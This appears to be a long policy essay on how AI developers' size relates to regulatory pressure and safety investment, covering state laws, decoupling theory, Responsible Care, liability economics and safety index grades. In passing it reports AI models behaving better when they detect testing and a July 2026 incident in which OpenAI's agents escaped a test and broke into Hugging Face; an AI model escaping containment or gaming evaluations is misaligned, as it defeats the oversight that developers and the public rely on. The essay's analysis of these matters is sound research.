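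Revenue is also a weaker measure than the spending test for this purpose. A laboratory that had raised $5 billion from investors and trained a frontier model, but sold nothing, would exceed Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold as soon as it planned to spend $1 billion in a year. Under SB 53, it would be a frontier developer with the lighter duties, however capable its model was.

### Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI

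Depending on how the law defines the largest developers, the same company could be in the top regulatory tier in Europe and exempt in California. Mistral, a French company, has far less revenue than Google, but if it trains a model with more than 10^25 operations, the European presumption applies to it just as it would to Google. In California, the same model would have to pass a threshold ten times higher before Mistral had any duties as a frontier developer, and Mistral would also need $500 million in revenue before the heavier duties applied.

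DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for training capable models cheaply, is harder to cover with any kind of threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention it among the companies that reproduced the approach behind o1. A developer that reaches similar capability with little money could fall below compute, revenue and spending thresholds at once. California's legislators anticipated something like this, acknowledging in their findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that further legislation may then be necessary. Fines would presumably also be harder to collect from a company whose staff and assets are in China, because California's attorney general has to recover them through a civil action.

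The laws treat xAI as larger than it would look on its own, because they include the revenue of a developer's affiliates. An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. The revenue of other businesses that Elon Musk controls would therefore count towards the $500 million threshold for xAI, just as Alphabet's revenue counts for Google DeepMind. This settles which measure of size to use for legal purposes, but campaigners and journalists have no reason to follow the same definition.

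### Capability and the federal government

The federal government's reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model is the best evidence that something other than size attracts pressure. The Trump administration had been trying to reduce AI regulation. In December 2025 it created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 it asked Congress for a light national framework that would override those laws. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos a restricted release. The model had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help.

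According to CSIS, the White House then briefly considered, for the first time under this administration, requiring some form of government review before the most capable models were released. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said it was "studying possibly an executive order". On 12 June the government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. The executive order issued that month was much weaker than Hassett had suggested, since it only set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models.

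Company size poorly explains this. Alphabet and Microsoft both have much more revenue than Anthropic, but the directive named Anthropic's models. In April, Anthropic's model became more capable and the public learned about it, but the company did not suddenly grow. Money mattered only indirectly. The directive would probably have covered even a small company that somehow had such a model, but not a rich company without one.

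Pressure that began with one company's model also reached other developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models for the federal government, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. If the size of the parent company determined who got the government's attention, we would expect Google and Microsoft to have come first. The agreements are voluntary, so they may reflect what each developer was willing to offer as much as what the government wanted.

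Official pressure could be stronger than the formal record shows. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, claims that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI is campaigning for clearer federal rules, so it has a reason to describe the current system as arbitrary. If the claim is accurate, the pressure falls on developers with a new frontier model ready to release, and outsiders can't tell whether company size matters.

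### Inquiries, hearings and the employees' letter

Other pressure in 2026 fell on well-known companies. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition and consumer protection law, conducted an inquiry into large AI laboratories. A Senate inquiry and an Australian hearing concerned OpenAI.

This is weak evidence for the claim about size, because OpenAI would be an obvious target under almost any theory. It has large revenue, highly capable models and, in ChatGPT, probably the best-known product in the industry. It also makes public commitments on safety that a politician can quote back to it. A senator who cared only about dangerous capabilities could summon the same company as one who cared only about how many voters use a chatbot. An inquiry into several large laboratories is no more informative, because they also have the most capable models.

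Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta addressed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" to the US government after the year's incidents with rogue AI systems. They asked for a slowdown mechanism that would apply to their employers' rivals as well, and did not single out the biggest company.

All four employers are large, but that is weak evidence that large companies attract more protest from their staff. A company with 5,000 researchers can produce more signatures than one with 50 even if its staff are less worried. The share of relevant employees who signed at each developer would be a better measure. Staff at a company that recruits on its reputation for safety might also be more inclined to sign, and the company's own claims would then be creating some of the pressure on it.

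The various explanations fit the evidence unevenly.

| Pressure | Fell on | Does size explain it? | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Frontier developers, most heavily those above $500 million in revenue | Yes, up to the threshold | Training compute; the developer's own framework |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most advanced models | Only indirectly, through the cost of training | Training compute; capability or impact |
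| Export control directive | Anthropic | Poorly | Capability of Mythos |
| Senate inquiry and Australian hearing | OpenAI | Possibly | Consumer reach, capability, public commitments |
| Employees' letter | The US government and, indirectly, all frontier developers | Poorly | Incidents with rogue AI systems |

The companies also have some influence over the pressure they face. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed, while more modest ones that resemble existing industry practice became law. Early versions of the RAISE Act required third-party evaluations, but legislators dropped the requirement from the final text after fierce opposition. They added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the bill passed. SB 1047's successors did not include its requirement for a full shutdown capability. CSIS attributes the pattern partly to feedback from AI companies.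 This fits the idea that large organisations can resist demands as well as attract them, although it doesn't show how much of the resistance came from the largest developers.

### Separating size from its companions

A handful of prominent cases can't settle the question, because people remember the investigations that happened and not the companies that nobody investigated. A better test would count the investigations, lawsuits and critical news stories that each developer faced in each year, including developers with none. One could then estimate

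ln *N* = *a* + *b* ln *S* + *cK* + *dI* + *eU*,

where *N* is the expected number of such events, *S* is the developer's size, *K* the capability of its best model, *I* the number of recent incidents and *U* the number of users. If *b* stayed clearly above zero, larger companies would be attracting more pressure than their models, incidents and users could account for.

Size could still matter even if *b* fell to zero, because it may lead to pressure through the other variables. Revenue pays for computing power, computing power makes models more capable, and capable models frighten officials. Holding capability constant removes that part of the effect. This indirect effect is relevant to whether a company will face more pressure as it grows, but not to whether officials react to size itself. The estimates would be very uncertain in either case, because there are so few frontier developers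 and their size, capability and user numbers tend to rise together.

Incidents are particularly hard to count because the public often learns of them from the developer. A company that investigates carefully and publishes what it finds will appear to have more incidents than one that does neither, and may attract more scrutiny as a result. Outsiders will not be able to compare developers using the annual public reports on mandatory incident reporting that California plans from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029, because these will contain only anonymised and aggregated information about incidents.

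## Does outside pressure produce safety work or only its appearance?

A developer under pressure from regulators or the public has to show that it is acting on safety. Publishing a policy is usually cheaper than changing how it trains and releases models, and much easier for outsiders to see. Sociologists described this problem decades ago in schools, hospitals and ordinary businesses, and later researchers measured it in a few industries. Outside pressure improved safety in some of those industries but not others, and the differences help predict which kinds of pressure will work on AI developers.

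### How policy and practice come apart

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, tried to explain why organisations have so many departments, job titles and written policies. Researchers kept finding organisations in which staff often broke the rules, decisions had no effect, and inspections were too vague to control anything. These findings cast doubt on the usual explanation that departments, titles and policies help people coordinate their work.

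Meyer and Rowan argue that laws, professions and public opinion create a shared idea of what a proper organisation has, and that an organisation gains legitimacy by fitting this idea. Legitimacy brings in money and customers and protects managers from charges of negligence, whether or not the new department does any good. But following every policy to the letter would often make the organisation less efficient, and dropping the policies would lose it support, so it keeps them without fully following them. Managers then avoid inspecting too closely and rely on what Meyer and Rowan call "a logic of confidence and good faith". The result is decoupling, in which an organisation formally adopts a policy but its daily practice, or the results of that practice, stay the same.

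One example is the No Smoking sign, which a building needs to avoid charges of negligence even if nobody enforces it. A rule can go unenforced like this without anyone being dishonest.

Meyer and Rowan also thought that efficiency matters more than appearances when customers can easily judge what an organisation produces. Customers and governments can inspect a car more easily than a school graduate. A customer soon finds out whether an AI model writes working code, but has no easy way to find out whether it would help a stranger make a pathogen. If the theory is right, decoupling should be most common in the kind of safety that protects third parties, which the market also rewards least.

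### Compliance with an ambiguous law

Companies can also comply with a law symbolically, as the sociologist Lauren Edelman explained in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992). The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination in employment without making clear what an employer had to do to comply, and enforcement was weak. Edelman used a survey of 346 American organisations to study how employers responded. Many created equal opportunity offices and anti-discrimination rules, which were visible signs of good faith but left managers a lot of freedom over whom they hired. As these structures spread, people came to regard them as what compliance meant. In later work, Edelman and her colleagues found that judges often accepted such structures as evidence of fair treatment without looking closely at whether they worked, which meant that companies had partly decided what the law required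 of them.

Safety frameworks leave similar room for interpretation, and developers write the ambiguous wording themselves. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, gives an example from the Midas Project, a group that tracks breaches of these policies. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. Gallagher says this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to evaluate. Two outside critics concluded that the wording was clear. The Midas Project is also a critic, but it is right that no independent body could settle the question before the release.

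### Policies that nobody follows and policies that don't work

In 2012, the sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two problems that the word "decoupling" covers. An organisation may fail to carry out its policy, or carry it out faithfully without achieving the policy's purpose.

xAI's safety framework is a fairly clear case of a policy that a company did not carry out. According to Gallagher, xAI said in August 2025 that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9 per cent. xAI's explanation was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

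A safety policy can fail even when a developer follows it fully, for example if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than it otherwise would. Suppose a developer promises to test every release but tests only 60 per cent of them, and the tests catch 30 per cent of the dangerous behaviours in the models it tests. If the dangerous behaviours are evenly spread across releases, the developer catches 18 per cent of them. Testing every release would raise this only to 30 per cent, and going further would require better tests. Lawyers and auditors are well placed to improve compliance, but developing better tests takes research.

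### Responsible Care

The best-known test of a voluntary safety programme comes from the American chemical industry. Public opinion of the industry fell sharply in the 1980s, particularly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. The programme had ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment.

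King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996, and came from a federal inventory to which factories had to report their toxic emissions. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then calculated

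*RE* = *E* − *E\**,

where *E* is a facility's weighted emissions and *E\** is what one would expect from a facility of its size in its part of the industry. A positive *RE* means that the facility is dirtier than its peers. A company could therefore not look good simply by being small or by making something that pollutes little.

Larger and better-known companies joined the programme more often, as the theories of political costs and activist targeting predict. So did companies that polluted more than their peers. But King and Lenox found no evidence that joining made a company cut its emissions faster.

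The study could have missed some benefits. If Responsible Care taught good methods to suppliers and customers outside the association, or raised what the public expected of every company, non-members would have improved too and the comparison would not show it. Emissions were also only one part of the programme, which covered emergency planning and worker safety as well. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported Lenox's view that the industry as a whole had become cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. Outside pressure therefore seems to have reduced pollution across the industry, while membership added no improvement that he and King could detect.

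### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

Matthew Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, found much better results from a simple form of publicity. In 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, began issuing press releases about employers with serious violations, generally only if the fine exceeded a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions. An employer fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, so chance largely determined which of them got the publicity. The study therefore separates cause from effect better than King and Lenox's, since chemical companies chose whether to join Responsible Care.

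Johnson found that inspectors afterwards recorded 73 per cent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres of the one in the press release. Injuries also fell, so employers had apparently improved more than their paperwork. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

Several differences could explain why this publicity worked when membership of Responsible Care did not. OSHA's own inspectors had established the facts, while chemical companies graded themselves. OSHA also applied legal standards that employers had not written. Responsible Care's code on pollution required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described its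 approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for falling short, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other.

I suspect the most important difference is that a press release singles out one employer, while membership of Responsible Care made companies look alike to outsiders. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen", because a poor performer could point to its membership when critics complained. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which leaves each company with an incentive to let the others do the work.

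The comparison is imperfect because OSHA's press releases also reminded nearby employers that inspectors were active and that fines could be large. Fear of the law may therefore explain some of the apparent fear of embarrassment.

Like Responsible Care, AI safety frameworks let companies choose their own targets and, for the most part, judge their own progress. But the frameworks are public, whereas the chemical companies' self-assessments went to their trade association, and California can now fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. However, California's public reports on AI incidents will omit company names, and OSHA's press releases probably worked because they named the employer.

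### The White House commitments

In 2023, the Biden administration persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments had no penalties and no system for checking compliance. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outside experts try to make its model misbehave. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only documents the companies published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6 per cent of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

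The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80 per cent, and Apple scored lowest at 13.3 per cent. Average scores varied even more between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
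| Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The paper gives two figures for the security of model weights, and the difference between them matches whether Palantir gets no marks or full marks. Weight security is the weakest area under either figure. The high score for watermarks is misleading, because half of the companies made no audio or image models and passed automatically. Without the four watermark indicators, the overall average would be about 47 per cent.

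All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising, but only five reported safety evaluations.

The seven companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, while the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6 per cent. Two extra months can hardly explain this gap, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Six of the first seven belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and they are the six highest scorers. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 36.7 per cent. This is only one company, but its score suggests that signing early did little by itself.

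The study can't show whether the commitments changed what any company did, because it has no scores from before 2023. It also measures disclosure rather than safety work. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a developer with excellent security could score zero by not disclosing it, and some secrecy about security is sensible. Conversely, Meta received a point for protecting children because of its work with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents abuse from being detected.

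The low average is still a problem for a simple version of Meyer and Rowan's theory. If companies adopt policies to look good, they should at least have documented how they kept a public promise to the White House. Many didn't, perhaps because nobody was checking. Pressure that ends once a company makes a promise may be too weak to produce even the appearance of safety work.

### What safety documents leave vague

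De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied the language of 75 public documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, collected by July 2025. They found that the companies described safety as a responsibility shared with users, governments and civil society, but were vague about who would answer for actual harm. The companies also welcomed outside oversight in general terms while asking for limits on it. Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible", and Google recommended caution about changing liability rules.

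Symbolic compliance would look roughly like this from outside, but a careful company might also write this way if its lawyers had warned it against admitting fault in advance. A developer with a large safety programme could publish the same sentences as one with none. De and colleagues had no internal documents, and they acknowledge that their method depends on interpretation. Their study is evidence of what the companies are prepared to promise in public, but it can't show whether they keep those promises.

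### When the standard itself slips

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is about companies that take their safety procedures seriously and fail anyway. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the concept of normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time a shuttle returned safely, the erosion seemed more acceptable. Pressure to keep to the schedule gradually reversed the burden of proof, and by the night before the launch, the engineers who wanted to delay had to prove that flying was unsafe.

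Here people lower the written standard to match what they have been doing without consequences, so an auditor who checked only whether they followed their own rules might find nothing wrong. In decoupling, by contrast, the standard stays the same and practice departs from it.

Barkett and colleagues see the same conditions at AI developers. Competition makes testing look like a source of delay, and each release without a disaster makes the next one easier to approve. Safety researchers may also lack the authority to stop a launch, and the companies do most of their own testing. They compare this self-testing to the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months of each other. Boeing's own employees had done much of the safety analysis on behalf of the federal regulator.

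The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Barkett and colleagues chose famous disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. We don't know how many organisations had similar habits and never had an accident, or corrected themselves in time. For AI, the paper relies partly on public resignations by safety researchers and on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident proves that containment failed, but proving that standards had slipped beforehand would require internal records of what OpenAI's staff had considered acceptable a year or two earlier.

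### Can an empty policy gain force later?

Defenders of safety frameworks can accept much of this criticism and still think a weak policy is better than none. A company that adopts a policy for show usually has to hire people to run it, keep records and make public promises, and each of these gives someone a way to demand more later.

Edelman noticed that the people employed in equal opportunity offices helped to decide what compliance meant inside the organisation, and that some became advocates for the law. A safety team could do the same, but only if it has some authority. In the White House study, only Google and Inflection got credit for giving their trust and safety teams enough resources or power.

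Records and promises help outsiders hold developers to account. The Midas Project could criticise xAI's release only because xAI had published a numerical limit. Promises can also become legally binding, as developers' frameworks did under SB 53.

Responsible Care, a voluntary programme, became stricter over time. By 2002, when the Duke Chronicle reported the industry's reply to its critics, the programme had replaced its old codes with a modernised management system and had a mandatory security programme with third-party checks. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped the programme achieve its promise. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and stricter rules do not show that emissions fell. But the defenders would predict this sequence, since the programme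 gave researchers a claim to test and their results embarrassed the industry.

It also took 13 years. AI developers release new models every few months, so a policy that took that long to work would come too late for many generations of models.

A developer can also respond to enforcement by promising less. Gallagher describes the separate framework Anthropic wrote for SB 53 as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic later weakened the voluntary policy too, dropping its core pledge to pause. If a law punishes broken promises but sets few requirements for what developers must promise, every developer has a reason to write a framework it can't fail to follow.

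## Do larger AI developers invest more in safety?

Spending should be a better guide than published safety frameworks to whether size matters, because a framework can commit a developer to very little. Economists have several reasons to expect larger companies to spend more on safety, but these don't all imply the same relationship between size and spending. The evidence is also thin because developers disclose little about their safety budgets. The broadest recent comparison grades nine companies on their practices rather than their spending.

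### Economic reasons for a size effect

Much safety work costs the same however many customers a developer has. A method for detecting deception in a model takes as much research for a million users as for a hundred million. Other costs grow with use, such as the computing power for monitoring what a model does. If *F* is the fixed cost, *R* is revenue and *v* is the variable cost as a share of revenue, then

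total spending = *F* + *vR*, and spending as a share of revenue = *F*/*R* + *v*.

Suppose *F* is $200 million and *v* is 3 per cent. A developer with $2 billion in revenue would spend $260 million, or 13 per cent of its revenue. A developer with $50 billion would spend $1.7 billion, more than six times as much but only 3.4 per cent of its revenue. Both would do the same research and equally thorough monitoring, so we can't judge which company is trying harder from total spending or share of revenue alone.

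A small developer can also benefit from research that a larger one paid for. Amodei counts this as part of the race to the top, since other companies can adopt a safety method once its inventor publishes it. The small developer's models may then be safer than one would expect from its budget.

Another reason to expect larger developers to invest more in safety is that a company with spare money can fund work that won't bring returns soon. Kahn (2026) reports in *The big takeaways and big questions from Anthropic's S-1* that Anthropic had free cash flow of $3.9 billion between January and June 2026. But it had also signed contracts for computing power worth roughly $800 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi. Kahn points out that Anthropic can't cancel most of its computing contracts, while its customers can easily switch to a competitor.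 A company in that position needs its revenue to keep growing, and may feel less able to accept a delay than a smaller company with few commitments.

A large developer also has more to lose from a damaged reputation. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 the year before. An accident that drove away a tenth of them would cost the company far more than it would have a year earlier. However, harm that nobody could trace to the company would not threaten its reputation.

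### The judgment-proof problem

Liability gives a more precise reason to expect a size effect. A court can't collect more money than a company has, so a company whose assets are smaller than the harm it could cause will not expect to pay for all of it. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. The economist Steven Shavell analysed its incentives in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If an accident has probability *p* and would cause harm *H*, and the company has assets *A*, its expected cost is

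*p* × min(*H*, *A*).

If a company has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion in harm, its expected liability is $1 billion if it could pay for all of the harm, but only $20 million if it has $2 billion in assets. A $15 million safeguard that halved the risk would reduce expected liability by $500 million for the larger company but only $10 million for the smaller one. The larger company would therefore install it and the smaller one would not, even though the public would benefit just as much in either case.

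Both companies could pay for $1 billion of harm, so they have the same incentive to prevent accidents of that size. The theory therefore predicts that larger developers will do more to prevent catastrophes, but not necessarily everyday harms.

Every developer is judgment-proof for the worst catastrophes, meaning it could not pay for all the harm. If a pandemic caused $10 trillion of harm, a company worth $1.3 trillion, as Anthropic was soon after its stock market debut, could lose at most 13 per cent of that amount. It would still have a stronger incentive to prevent the pandemic than a small company would, but it would value a safeguard at only about an eighth of the safeguard's benefit to the public.

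Which assets matter depends on whether we consider a developer's shareholders or the victims of a catastrophe. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, according to Mowshowitz, and its share sale then raised $81 billion, according to the Associated Press. Its shareholders could lose the company's whole market value, including expected future profits, so they have more incentive to avoid a catastrophe than the cash alone would suggest. Victims seeking compensation would be in a worse position, because they might have to share what was left with suppliers and other creditors. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that the prospectus also warns of liabilities that insurance may not cover.

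A rich parent company doesn't automatically solve the problem either, because courts usually treat a parent and its subsidiary as separate companies. A large group could therefore put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets. The state AI laws count affiliates' revenue when deciding whether a developer is large, but that doesn't make the affiliates pay for an accident.

The calculations so far assume strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. thezvi quotes Amodei as supporting a rule that instead holds companies responsible when they fail to take reasonable care. Suppose a court would count the $15 million safeguard as reasonable care. Installing it would then save the company with $2 billion in assets its whole expected liability of $20 million, instead of half, so the company would pay for the safeguard. A company with $1 billion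 in assets would save only $10 million and would still go without. A fault-based rule can therefore make small companies more careful, but not the smallest.

### Staff and computing power

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes its finances in detail, but journalists have mostly reported its figures on revenue and computing power. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55 per cent of its revenue. (Kahn gives $5.6 billion, perhaps because he counts fewer kinds of cost.) Amodei says in his first essay on pacing the frontier that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI risks and informing the public about them, but he gives no number. If that fraction were 5 per cent of the computing bill,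 it would be about $450 million for the half-year, and at 20 per cent it would be about $1.8 billion.

Staff numbers are hard to interpret as well. If each of the more than 100 employees whom Anthropic moved to safety work in November costs $1 million a year, the transfer costs about $100 million, or 0.15 per cent of annual revenue of $65 billion. Anthropic probably gave up more than that, because Rojas (2026) writes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that they came from the teams dedicated to pushing the frontier. But we can't tell whether this was a big change without knowing how many people already worked on safety or how many technical employees Anthropic has. Mathur adds that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number could reflect how hard the staff worked or how insecure the systems were.

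An AI developer can become much larger without keeping all its safety teams, as OpenAI did. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* reports that OpenAI disbanded teams focused on safety and that many of its safety researchers left. Sam Altman, its chief executive, explained that his "vibes" don't fit with much traditional AI safety work. This doesn't prove that OpenAI's total safety effort fell, because a company can close a safety team and move its members elsewhere.

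In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its new safety monitoring added about 20 per cent in extra computing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Detectors that use little computing power check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more capable AI agents for a closer look.

Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that the 20 per cent increase applies only to the computing work that OpenAI monitors, not to all its resources, and that it varies a lot with the type of work. OpenAI requires monitoring when it trains its most capable models by trial and error or tests them with tools, and whenever anyone uses Astra. If those activities took up 30 per cent of its computing power, monitoring would increase its total computing by 6 per cent. Because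 the extra computing grows with use, a smaller developer with the same system might well face a similar percentage increase.

Published safety papers are easier to count than safety spending, but counting them understates the work of any company that keeps its findings secret. A large developer could also publish more safety papers than a small one while spending a smaller share of its budget on safety.

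### Delays in training and release

Anthropic's six-week delay could have been expensive even though the company went on selling its existing models. As a rough illustration, annual revenue of $65 billion comes to $7.5 billion in six weeks. If the next model would have raised sales by 20 per cent, the delay would cost $1.5 billion in revenue, minus whatever customers spent later instead. That is 15 times the annual cost of the staff transfer under the earlier assumption, and would make the delay the most expensive part of the announcement. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed 20 per cent.

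Scripps News reports that Anthropic also introduced a shorter, recurring delay of 14 days before it uses a newly trained model in research on future models.

Amodei said that no security or safety incident prompted the six-week delay. The decision may also predate the listing that made the company so valuable. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic had already disclosed in its October prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. If this was the same delay, becoming a trillion-dollar public company can't have caused it, though Anthropic's earlier growth might have.

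OpenAI's delays followed an incident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. It then paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted this with Meta, which has a much larger business. By November, OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and required stronger evidence of a model's good behaviour throughout training, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI accepts that these requirements slow its releases.

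OpenAI may not have expected the delays to cost much. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic eyes IPO despite AI safety warnings* reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September that slower releases of advanced models would not undermine its revenue growth. She had a reason to reassure investors, since OpenAI was in talks to raise money at a valuation of at least $1.2 trillion. But if she was right, a company of that size can rely for a while on revenue from its existing models, unlike a startup without a successful product.

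### What society should spend

None of these figures shows how much investment in safety would be enough. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones considered how much society as a whole should spend to make human extinction from AI less likely.

Jones starts from how much people value small reductions in their own risk of dying, which economists estimate partly from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. A common American figure is about $10 million per life. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. If the danger will arrive within 10 to 20 years, this could justify spending very roughly 5 to 10 per cent of national income every year, provided the money removed the risk.

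Spending might not eliminate the risk, so Jones also uses a model in which each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. Society gives up some consumption now for a better chance of survival, and should keep spending until an extra dollar buys only a dollar's worth of safety. The right amount depends on how large the risk is and how far spending can reduce it, both of which are very uncertain. If spending achieves very little, the best amount can be zero. But over a wide range of assumptions, Jones finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is worthwhile, even without counting the welfare of future generations.

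For the United States, 1 per cent of GDP is about $300 billion a year, more than four times Anthropic's annual revenue. No single developer could spend that much, so the estimate isn't a target for any one company. Jones's method is more useful for showing how far a developer's financial incentives fall short. At $10 million per life, a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the United States has an expected cost of about $34 trillion. For the shareholders of a company worth $1.3 trillion, the expected loss is $13 billion, about 2,600 times smaller. Doubling the company's size would reduce the ratio only to 1,300. (The shareholders would presumably also mind dying, which this calculation leaves out.)

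### How the AI Safety Index grades developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a comparison across more companies. The institute is a non-profit organisation that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its Summer 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and organised it under 37 indicators in six areas:

- risk assessment (6 indicators)
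- current harms (9)
- safety frameworks (4)
- existential safety, which includes research on controlling future systems (4)
- governance and accountability (4)
- information sharing (10)

Seven outside experts in AI research and governance graded the companies, although not every expert graded every area. Experts could decide how to weight the indicators within an area. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, averaged the experts' grades in each area, and then averaged the six area scores. Because the areas count equally and existential safety has fewer indicators than information sharing, each existential safety indicator tends to count for more.

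The institute also sent each company 35 questions about matters such as whistleblowing and outside testing. Only five of the nine answered.

The table's two size columns show rough bands for market value or private valuation in the first half of 2026. One covers the whole corporate group, such as Alphabet for Google DeepMind and SpaceX for xAI. The other covers the developer alone, where it has had a separate valuation. The New Indian Express' *Five things to know about Anthropic* reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, which put it ahead of OpenAI for the first time. DeepSeek's value is unclear, but it is almost certainly in the lowest band.

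| Company | Overall score and grade | Existential safety | Answered survey | Value of whole group | Value of developer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | D+ | Yes | $500 billion to $1 trillion | $500 billion to $1 trillion |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | D+ | Yes | $500 billion to $1 trillion | $500 billion to $1 trillion |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | D | Yes | Over $1 trillion | No separate value |
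| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | F | Yes | Over $1 trillion | No separate value |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | Yes | Under $500 billion | Under $500 billion |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | No | Under $500 billion | No separate value |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | F | No | Over $1 trillion | Under $500 billion |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | No | Under $500 billion | Under $500 billion |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | No | Under $500 billion | Under $500 billion |

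### Do the scores rise with size?

Score and size are somewhat related. The five companies whose groups are worth more than $500 billion average 1.78, and the other four average 0.64. Of the 126 ways to choose four of the nine companies, only 3 give an average of 0.64 or less, so a gap this large would be unlikely if scores were unrelated to size.

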